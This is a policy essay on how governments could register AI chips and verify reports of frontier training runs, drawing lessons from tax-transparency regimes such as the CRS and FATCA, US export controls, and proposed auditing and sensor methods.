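
In a simple chip registry, the manufacturer would give every chip a number and make the first entry. The seller and the buyer would both confirm each later sale, so that a seller couldn't keep chips it claimed to have sold. Cloud companies would record large rentals, and owners would report chips that had been destroyed or stolen. Small sales could be exempt, since some powerful chips go into computers for games or video editing.

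Such a register would have two advantages over the registers of company owners. The buyer and seller can both confirm a chip sale, whereas a company files its ownership details alone. Records should also be easier to match, because a chip's serial number could stay the same in every country, unlike a company's registration number.

The register would still have trouble with shell companies, and an owner could hide a sale by falsely reporting that chips had been destroyed. Chips sold before the register began, or made in countries that had not joined, would be missing unless their owners registered them. The register would also have to track rentals, because the company that owns a chip may have nothing to do with the model trained on it.

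### The beneficial owner of a training run

Suppose a Canadian developer wants to train a large model. Its Irish subsidiary rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia from a local landlord that runs the data centre and acts as the cloud provider. The landlord leases the chips from a Japanese leasing company, which owns them. Engineers in Canada start the run over the internet, and the finished model goes to Canada.

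Even if no company in this arrangement is hiding anything, the contract in Malaysia names an Irish customer, the chips belong to a Japanese company, and the developer may own nothing outside Canada except its shares in the subsidiary. Under the CRS, a bank would probably class such a customer as an active company and report the account only to Ireland, without naming the Canadian parent. A similar rule for training runs would fail to identify the developer, the most important company in the arrangement.

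An agreement could instead require the compute provider to identify who controls its customer, as banks must do for passive companies under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). No existing agreement assigns responsibility for reporting training runs, but the CRS suggests the following arrangement.

| Who reports | What the report contains | First recipient | Governments that receive a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
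| Canadian developer | The run, its estimated compute and where it takes place | Canada | Ireland and Malaysia |
| Irish subsidiary | The rental contract and the parent it acts for | Ireland | Canada and Malaysia |
| Malaysian landlord | The customer, the company behind it and the chip-hours | Malaysia | Canada and Ireland |
| Japanese leasing company | The number and location of the chips, and who leases them | Japan | Malaysia |

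Canada could then compare the developer's figure with the landlord's. If the developer reported nothing, the landlord's report would reveal the run. Malaysia could compare the landlord's chip-hours with the number of chips the Japanese company said it had supplied. If Malaysia stayed out of the agreement, Japan would at least know that 20,000 chips were in Malaysia and could tell Canada or Ireland, if the agreement allowed it. None of these governments would know who was using the chips.

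The landlord needs a test for deciding whose run it is. Egan and Heim use the American definition of a beneficial owner, which, like the British one, covers anyone who controls the company or owns about a quarter of it. That would identify the Canadian developer if it owned the whole subsidiary. But suppose the developer owned only 20%, a group of investment funds owned the rest, and a private contract gave the developer sole use of the model. A test based only on shareholding would identify the funds, even though the developer would decide what to train and would keep the result.

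The beneficial owner of a training run is better defined as whoever decides what to train or controls who may copy, use or change the finished model's parameters. This definition is an inference from the tax and ownership rules. It could identify two companies, for instance if they paid for a model together and each kept a copy, and the report should then name both. Tax rules have to trace ownership to a person because a person owes the tax, but an AI regulator can often stop at a company that has the staff to answer questions and the power to halt the run. It would need to find the people behind the company only when the last company in the ownership chain was a shell.

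The landlord can't verify all of this. It can ask for the subsidiary's ownership records, but it may never see the contract that assigns the model. The developer therefore still needs to file its own report, and the law could make the subsidiary responsible for naming the developer truthfully.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

The United States now applies a version of this test to Chinese companies. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and from November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to sell these chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported that the government restated this requirement in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

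Renting was treated differently, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore give customers remote use of chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to them. Egan and Heim had pointed out the gap in 2023. They advised against a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services because they thought it would send customers to other suppliers and leave the United States knowing less about those customers.

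The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

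"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The American rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a leading model quickly. It is also simpler to apply, because a supplier can count chips before anyone uses them, without having to decide which computation belongs to which run.

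The rule covers some obvious ways to avoid it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't put 700 chips in each of three linked buildings and stay below the threshold. A licence is also needed if a data centre first uses the chips to serve permitted customers and later switches to Chinese ones, even if the chips' holder at that point took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A supplier will have to judge whether a customer's work qualifies for this exemption, much as a bank has to judge whether a company is active or passive.

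American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding questions. The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

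The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, suggests how hard it can be to identify the end user of AI chips. According to reports that Johnson cites, Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and part of the hardware may have reached China. Nvidia knew the buyer's name and address, but it was unclear who would end up with the chips.

Ownership by individuals could cause further difficulty, because the licensing test is based on a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent company. If a few people in China directly owned a company that really was run from Singapore, it would have no Chinese parent. The supplier would have to investigate the owners, but it is less clear that their residence alone would make a licence necessary.

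A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, which Stan says it must do every month. The exporter's reports are a form of third-party reporting and amount to a partial register of chips, covering only sales to American companies in those five countries.

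No results were available in early December 2026, and the rule is a poor model for general reporting. It restricts access to chips, whereas a reporting system would not restrict lawful runs. A supplier that wants a licence tells the government about computing capacity, but no one has to report when a training run starts or how large it is. The remote-access control also does not cover American developers' own runs.

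In the earlier example, the control would apply if the developer at the top of the chain were Chinese, even though the customer was Irish, the landlord Malaysian and the owner of the chips Japanese. It would not apply if the developer were Canadian. The chips would normally still need an American licence because they were going to Malaysia and neither the landlord nor the developer had an American parent. So the US government would have a record of the chips, but Canada would learn of the run only if the developer or another government told it.

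## Checking reports and finding undeclared training runs

A regulator has to check whether the figures in reports on training runs are true, and also look for runs that nobody reported. Better checks on reports will not reveal unreported runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) both divide verification into these two tasks. Both papers concern agreements that restrict AI development, which need more checks than a reporting system does.

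Governments have so far done little to check reports or find undeclared training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them. The European Commission has since gained the power to inspect models, but a finished model does not show how much computation went into it.

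### Comparing a report with other records

In the earlier example, a training run used 20,000 chips for 90 days. The developer calculates from the model's size and training data that the run used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner of the data centre separately reports 43.2 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have done about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the developer's figure implies a utilisation of 39%. That is well within the usual 20–60%, so the two reports are consistent.

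If the developer had declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, the implied utilisation would be about 6%. Few companies would rent 20,000 chips for three months and use so little of their capacity, so the regulator would have good reason to ask questions. But any utilisation in the usual range would look normal, and the top of that range is three times the bottom. The comparison can therefore expose a large understatement but not a moderate one. It also works only if the declared compute and the rental figures come from different companies, since a developer that supplied both could make them agree.

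Electricity records provide another check, including where the developer owns the data centre. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the run would use about 65 gigawatt-hours. If the site's meter recorded 97 gigawatt-hours over the same 90 days, the other 32 would be enough for about 21.6 million more chip-hours, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation. That could be an undeclared run three times the EU's threshold, or the computing needed to answer users' questions.

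A mismatch justifies further questions but doesn't prove that a report is false, as Danish auditors found when they checked foreign banks' data. When findings about AI are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific question, and demand more intrusive checks only if doubts remain.

### Corrected revenue in Ecuador

Evidence from Ecuador suggests that checking only one reported figure may achieve very little. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied companies that had reported less revenue than other records indicated. When the tax authority told them about the discrepancy, companies raised their reported revenue, and they matched the authority's own estimate if it gave one. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit barely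 rose and the authority collected little more tax.

Some of the extra costs may have been real, since a company that hides sales may also leave out the related purchases. But the authority had independent records of revenue and much weaker evidence on costs, and the companies adjusted the figure it could not easily check.

A regulator that could verify only total chip-hours might have the same problem with AI, although this is an inference. A developer asked to explain 21.6 million chip-hours could accept the total but say it had used the chips to answer users' questions, test safety or run experiments that it later discarded. The Commission's guidelines generally exclude all of these from a model's training compute. The regulator would therefore need evidence of what the chips were used for, as well as how long they ran.

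### Auditing a company's workload logs

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence. The proposal is meant to slow AI development by limiting the share of computing that companies spend on making models more capable, but the records would also be useful for reporting.

Each company would keep a database of every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used, the person or account responsible, and details such as the code, data or model involved. Staff and AI software would then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, developing more capable models and other research, and estimate how much capacity was idle. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 64% of the computing goes to developing capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle.

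The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. The disclosure would list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, from the research that the company says does not improve capabilities. A company has most reason to put doubtful work in this category, so the sample does roughly what an audit of costs would have done in Ecuador.

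Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would withstand companies determined to evade it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even against such companies. Nobody has yet tried this system, and the estimate assumes that auditors can deal with the two problems that worry Dean and Larsen most, which are computing that a company leaves out of its records and work that it puts in the wrong category. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they add that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

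Even a 6% error could represent a lot of computing. If the error is a share of all the company's computing, 6% of what the 20,000 chips in the example can do in a year is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU's threshold. For a developer with ten times as many chips, the error could be ten times as large. The proposal also measures how a company divides its computing, not the size of any one run. An auditor could probably use the same logs to add up all the jobs that contributed to a particular model, but would have to settle the disputes over what counts.

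### Evidence for later checks

The company writes its own logs, so an auditor needs a way to test them. One method, which researchers call proof of learning, is to repeat part of the training. Developers usually save copies of a model's parameters during training. An auditor can rerun training from one copy with the declared code and data, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

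Suppose the developer in the example saved a copy every hour, dividing the run into 2,160 stretches. Repeating 20 of them would take about 1% of the original computing. If a tenth of the stretches were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one 88% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to fabricate records that pass a simple test. The auditor also learns nothing about other work on the same chips by repeating declared work.

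*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would make records hard to change afterwards. It would sit on every data link between a group of chips and the outside world and calculate a hash of all the data that passed. A hash is a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the data. Even a small change to the data produces a different code, and reconstructing the data from the code alone is impractical.

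The auditor would keep the hashes while the developer kept the data. Months later, the auditor could pick some hashes at random and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would compare the data with the developer's account of its work, without showing the data to the auditor. The developer could also monitor what the device sent out of the building to make sure it sent only hashes.

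A random sample can be surprisingly small. If a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the developer has a million records or a trillion. But some records may represent far more computing than others, so a small share of false records could still conceal a large run.

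The device does not yet exist. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version. They leave the problem of repeating the work exactly to others, and they assume that someone monitors the building to make sure no data leaves by another route. The device would also detect secret work only indirectly, when the results left the data centre.

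Companies are working on related tools for finished models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular response. The proof covers a model's use and not its training, but it could eventually help a regulator confirm how much of a developer's computing went to users, which is the hardest part of the account to check from chip-hours alone.

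### Undeclared runs at known sites

If a data centre declares that its chips only answer users' questions, the building's electricity meter can't confirm this, but measurements at each chip might. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip while it was idle, answering questions or training a model. Without any examples of training, software learned what the current looked like during the two permitted activities, idling and answering questions, and raised an alarm whenever it looked different.

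It flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods in which the chip was training, including when Kimpson used five ways to disguise the work. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. At the observed rate, a site with a sensor on each of 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. That may be manageable, because a large run would set off thousands of sensors at the same time and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. A more serious weakness is that the software depends on a clean recording of permitted work. If the recording is corrupted, the software can miss training without any sign of a problem, so someone other than the operator would need to supervise the recording.

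Such sensors would also have to do more in a reporting system. Kimpson's method can test a promise not to train at all, but a reporting system allows training. At a site with one declared run, an alarm for training would not show whether the run was larger than declared or whether the chips were training a second model. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) similarly considers it harder to check that training stays below a FLOP limit than to check that no training takes place.

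Cloud companies can look for undeclared training with data they already have. Ansari reports that software using measurements such as power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if training jobs are rare, most of the jobs it flags can be false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will find 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Researchers also haven't systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. It could still be useful now as a first filter, with staff checking flagged jobs against customers' declarations.

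### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these methods helps if the regulator does not know that a data centre exists. A regulator can look for hidden capacity by subtracting the chips at known sites from the total that manufacturers have sold, but public information is not yet good enough for this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

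Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips. It looked for large facilities using public sources such as building permits, company documents and satellite images, so the low figure does not mean that owners had hidden the rest. Governments could probably locate many more with sales and customs records, but they would start with several million chips to account for, and the example run needs only 20,000.

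Satellites can find large data centres because their cooling equipment looks different from that of other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The example run draws 30 megawatts, well above that limit. Satellites are much better suited to a high reporting threshold than a low one. If the 10,000 chips each do 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and run at 40% of that, they reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and California's 10²⁶ in about ten.

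Electricity companies could find some sites that satellites miss. But other computing, such as weather forecasting or scientific simulations, can also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often a search based on power use would raise a false alarm. Spreading training over several sites or providers makes detection harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before other kinds of enforcement do. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing, inspectors will have to look for smaller buildings, of which there are many more. Tracking new chips individually from the factory does not have this weakness. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start of the agreement.

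That is optimistic, since it assumes no new chips go missing and every country able to make them takes part. But even imperfect tracking would limit the problem largely to chips sold before tracking began. Those chips will wear out and provide a shrinking share of the world's computing, much as the CRS exemption for older company accounts matters less each year. The longer governments wait to start a register, the more untracked chips there will be.

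### Leaks and informants

Routine tax reports contain only what banks decide to report. Much of what researchers know about the omissions comes from files taken without permission, including files from HSBC and the Isle of Man bank. A tax office studying the files it received from the island could not have found the accounts missing from that bank's reports.

Leaks can also deter people who are not named in them. Johannesen and Stolper (2021), in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, studied the first large leak of customer data from a haven bank, LGT in Liechtenstein, which became public in 2008. Depositors suddenly withdrew money from havens, and the share prices of banks known to help tax evaders fell, with the largest falls at the banks most involved in evasion. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects. The withdrawals suggest that customers saw a greater risk of exposure, but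 they do not prove that those customers began to pay tax.

Some governments pay for information. In 2012 the US tax authority awarded $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who had described how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money. UBS had paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the case and handed over the names of some clients. Birkenfeld also went to prison for helping a client evade tax, which may have discouraged other bankers from coming forward.

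A large training run also involves many people who could report it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out others who would have noticed a large run, such as staff who built or maintained the data centre. However, AI systems are taking over more of the engineering work, so fewer people may know about future runs. A government that wanted to keep a run secret could also choose the staff carefully.

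Under the programme that Baker and colleagues describe, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared. This matters because an engineer may know about a run but not that the company failed to report it. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, making it harder for an employer to silence them. They could report anonymously and might receive a reward. The programme would cover only breaches of the agreement, and reports would not be public, which would give trade secrets some protection.

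California's frontier AI act protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. But the act does not require developers to declare large training runs, so failing to declare one is not in itself a breach.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared runs without the consent of the country concerned. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. Countries without strong agencies would have to rely on what others chose to tell them, and could find it hard to judge an accusation if the accuser would not reveal its source.

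### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods into six layers, three that use technology and three that rely on people. If the layers were fully developed, the regulator could use each one both to test declared work and to look for undeclared work, so it would still have evidence if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists and what is missing |
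|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Some features are already common, but they are not secure enough for rival states |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Designs exist on paper, and the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors | Devices measure power use or other physical signs, and trusted computers compare them with declared work | Kimpson's tests are promising, but nobody has shown that sensors can account for a whole data centre |
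| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches to inspectors | Governments could set these up soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Inspectors already do this in other fields, but a well-prepared group may be able to lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and other sources | Agencies already exist, but other countries may be unable to check their findings |

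Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, inspections of suspected sites and financial audits as supplements to the six, because none can fully complete any part of the task or withstand a determined attempt to evade it. They can still help inspectors decide where to look. For example, a financial audit might show that a company had paid for far more computing than it declared, and interviews could then establish what it had bought.

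The layers have to cover every way of concealing a run, because a developer that wants to conceal one will choose the way least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false reports but find only 30% of hidden data centres. A developer with access to a hidden data centre would then face a 30% risk of detection, even if checks on reports improved. The Isle of Man bank had a similar imbalance. It reported nearly all the individuals it was supposed to report, but much less of the money that people held through companies.

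This is also why several layers are better than a single very good one. Two layers that each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre would together have a 75% chance, provided they failed for unrelated reasons. Human sources and technical devices probably fail for different reasons. An employee might notice that someone had tampered with a sensor, and a sensor might record work that every employee had kept quiet about.

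The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, although nobody knows how often they would succeed. The technical layers need several more years. Baker and colleagues note that a sensor for every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. One for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could in principle build from existing parts and add to existing chips, but it would work only at sites with strict physical security.

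Security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, since they can record computations directly. They are also the hardest to trust, because the chip being monitored produces the evidence itself, and researchers have repeatedly defeated security features from leading manufacturers. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

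Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations. Ansari considers them useful when the operator cooperates but weak otherwise, because Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that secure features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip makers started in 2027, regulators could not expect to rely on these features until between 2032 and 2035.

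## Getting states to take part and comply

Inspectors need a government's permission to enter data centres in its territory, and foreign regulators usually need its help to obtain company records there. Tax authorities had the same problem when foreign laws protected bank secrecy. Governments overcame much of it by penalising refusal and making cooperation useful.

### FATCA's 30% withholding

The US Congress could not order a bank in Zurich to report its American customers, so it used the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to tax the US income of foreign banks that did not report. TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022), an audit by the official watchdog of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes how this works. A foreign institution that agrees to report receives an identification number. American banks and investment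 firms must withhold 30% of the interest, dividends and similar income they pay to any foreign institution without a valid number. Withholding began in July 2014.

Suppose a Swiss bank holds $1 billion of American shares and bonds for its customers that pay $40 million a year. If the bank refused to report, the customers would lose $12 million of that a year, even if hardly any of them were American. The bank might lose some American customers by reporting, but refusing could drive away many others.

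Many banks could not report to the IRS without breaking privacy laws at home, so the penalty aimed at banks also led their governments to remove these legal obstacles. By June 2020 the US Treasury had 113 agreements with other governments. In 99 of them, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. In the other 14, banks report to the IRS directly.

American payers withheld more than $4 billion between 2014 and 2022 from institutions outside the FATCA reporting system, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026). Some institutions therefore accepted the withholding or failed to register, but about 123,000 filed reports for 2022. Few other countries could have achieved this participation alone, because a large bank can do without Danish shares much more easily than American ones.

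### What the IRS did with the reports

The United States was much better at getting the data than at using it. In 2010 a congressional committee expected FATCA to raise $8.7 billion by 2020. By then the IRS had spent $574 million on FATCA and assessed about $14 million in penalties. These figures leave out any tax people paid because they expected their bank to report them, which the IRS has not measured.

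The IRS also ran a campaign against Americans with large foreign accounts who had not filed the required form. Its search flagged 1,609 people. Staff dropped 447 because of faulty data, such as invalid taxpayer numbers, and found that 757 had declared their accounts on another form. That left 405 who appeared to have broken the rules. The IRS referred 164 of them for possible examination but examined only 12, and charged five of those a total of $39.7 million in tax and $80,000 in penalties. The other 241 received letters, most of which did not ask for a reply. After the letters, 34 people amended their returns, adding about $1.4 million in tax.

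The records showed the 405 people with nearly $6.2 trillion in foreign accounts, almost $6 trillion of it held by just three of them. No three people are that rich, so these entries are almost certainly errors, and TIGTA excluded them from its averages. Some of the other balances may be wrong too. Even so, the 12 examinations produced an average of $3.3 million each in extra tax. More examinations would probably have been worthwhile, unless the IRS had already picked the best cases.

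The penalty for not filing the form starts at $10,000 and can reach $60,000. The 241 people who received letters had an average of $377 million in undeclared accounts, so even the maximum penalty would have been less than 0.02% of the average balance. None of them had to pay even the initial $10,000. FATCA therefore threatened banks with a much heavier penalty than their customers faced.

The IRS rejected most of the watchdog's recommendations. It had earlier described FATCA as a source of data for its general work rather than a compliance programme. Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Slams IRS Effort on Foreign-Asset Reporting Scofflaws* quotes the agency's reply that the audit "fails to consider fundamental aspects" of how the IRS enforces the law. Officials also blamed a shortage of staff, and the responsible division lost 742 revenue agents in the 2025 financial year. A heavy penalty for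 not reporting training runs could likewise produce reports that no government had the staff to use.

### Peer reviews

CRS members review one another through the Global Forum instead of using a withholding tax. Reviewers check whether a country has the necessary laws and agreements, and then whether it makes its banks report properly and sends the data abroad. The OECD's 2025 update gives the results of these reviews.

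| What reviewers tested | Countries and territories | Fully satisfactory | Needs improvement | Seriously deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and agreements | 118 | 73 | 41 | 4 |
| Practice | 108 | 68 | 19 | 21 |

The reviews have led many governments to improve their laws. Reviewers made 966 recommendations on legal frameworks, and governments have dealt with 735 of them. Enforcement has been harder to improve. The Bahamas and Belize, for example, had complete laws but serious gaps in enforcement. Many of the countries with weaker ratings checked whether institutions filed reports but did little to check whether the reports were accurate. Most of the ratings on enforcement date from 2022, so some countries may have improved since. A second round, which includes visits to each country, was due to produce its first results in 2026.

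A good rating does not mean that a country's reports cover most of the money. The Isle of Man received the top rating for both law and practice. Yet in 2018 the island bank whose files leaked did not report most of the money that residents of CRS countries held through active and passive companies, largely because the rules exempted that money. The ratings also cover only how countries collect and send data, so a country could get the top rating even if its tax office never opened the files it received.

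Other reviews assess how governments treat the information they receive. OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) covers the reports that multinationals file on their profits and taxes in each country. Reviewers assessed 142 jurisdictions, checking among other things whether they keep the reports confidential and use them appropriately. When governments exchange information on request, they also give feedback on their partners. OECD's *Enhanced monitoring report on the implementation of the standard on transparency* (2026) found that in 70% of the submissions analysed so far, governments were satisfied with the partner's cooperation. An AI agreement could use both methods. Developers would want proof that foreign governments protected their reports, and a government that kept receiving late or useless reports would know about the problem before anyone else.

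### Blacklists

A bad review matters more if it can lead to a blacklist. When the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions in 2009, some met its target of twelve agreements partly by signing them with one another, which did little to help the countries that were losing tax revenue. An AI agreement that judged countries by how many treaties they had signed would have the same weakness.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It can't fine a country, but it calls on its members to take precautions against those on its blacklist. Banks elsewhere may then delay payments from a blacklisted country, ask more questions about them, or stop dealing with the country's banks. This also affects honest businesses, giving them a reason to press their government for reform.

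Blacklists work best against countries that depend on others and can't easily retaliate. The European Union has published a list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions since 2017, and one of its criteria is participation in automatic exchange. The EU has not listed the United States, even though it never joined the CRS. A blacklist might therefore persuade a small country that hosts data centres to report training runs, but it would probably have little effect on the United States or China.

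### Reciprocity and the countries it leaves out

Countries also join the CRS because they want the data, which can bring in revenue. In 2025, Latin American tax authorities received information on more than 5 million foreign accounts worth €463 billion, according to RegFollower, a tax news service. VATupdate's *OECD strengthening capacities to advance tax transparency and mobilise domestic resources* (2026) reports that developing countries accounted for 70% of the €4 billion in extra revenue that governments identified in 2024.

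To receive data, a country must pass the necessary laws, make its own financial institutions report and keep foreign taxpayers' information secure. A poor country with few foreign depositors would have to build an expensive system to send data that hardly anyone needs. According to the OECD, the Global Forum did not require developing countries without a financial centre to join the exchange. This spared them the cost but left many without data on their own residents' foreign accounts.

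In AI, strict reciprocity would exclude even more countries. Most have no data centre or developer large enough for a frontier training run, so they would have no reports to send, even if millions of their citizens used the resulting models. An agreement could instead share basic reports with any country that kept them secure. The CRS already allows some members without an income tax to send data without receiving any. The suggestion that countries could receive AI reports without sending any is an inference from that practice.

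Countries that had little say in the OECD's rules are now trying to change them through a United Nations tax convention. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) covers the talks, including a session in Nairobi in December 2026. The group campaigns for the convention, so its account is not neutral. African countries, India and Brazil wanted a separate article on exchange of information, while France, Germany and Switzerland were among those that questioned the need for one or preferred an additional protocol. The African countries also wanted to drop the rule that information must be "foreseeably relevant", which is meant to prevent speculative searches. Brazil proposed regularly reviewing existing arrangements, taking account of developing countries' needs and capacities.

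OECD members have a reasonable case for keeping a system that already works for more than a hundred jurisdictions. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the convention should complement existing arrangements. Kenya argued that existing standards should conform to the convention. The United States had walked out of the talks in February 2025. Governments are due to agree on a final text around July 2027, according to Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026).

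The dispute comes more than a decade after the OECD published the CRS. If the few countries with leading developers wrote the AI reporting rules alone, other countries might later try to reopen them in the same way.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, based on whether their regulation of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling AI chips to those countries.

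The proposal draws on aviation, shipping and the FATF. In aviation, a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the results, but it doesn't ground aircraft. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards. China and the EU have related rules. A country whose airlines want to fly to these markets therefore has a strong reason to meet at least some of the standards.

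Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing access to certified markets. This could work well once most large economies had joined, but while there were few members, a country would lose little by staying out.

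To avoid two problems that arose in tax transparency, the plan would also let countries with little regulatory capacity ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, and would include countries without leading AI developers on the organisation's board. National regulators would normally deal with the companies, which would limit foreign inspectors' access to trade secrets.

The import ban is the weakest part of the proposal. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump, whereas an airport can easily tell which airline a plane belongs to. A ban on selling the models themselves would be easier to enforce. For a reporting system, certification could be much narrower, covering only whether a country collects accurate reports on training runs and shares them. This narrower version is an inference from the proposal.

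### Making chip supply conditional

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Each government could similarly stop domestic developers that refused oversight from acquiring large numbers of chips. The agreement would begin with a chip registry and later add random audits and security features in the chips.

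The proposal relies on AI chips having few suppliers. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each nuclear-related good under export controls. Advanced chips are therefore probably the closest equivalent in AI to the American payments that gave FATCA its force.

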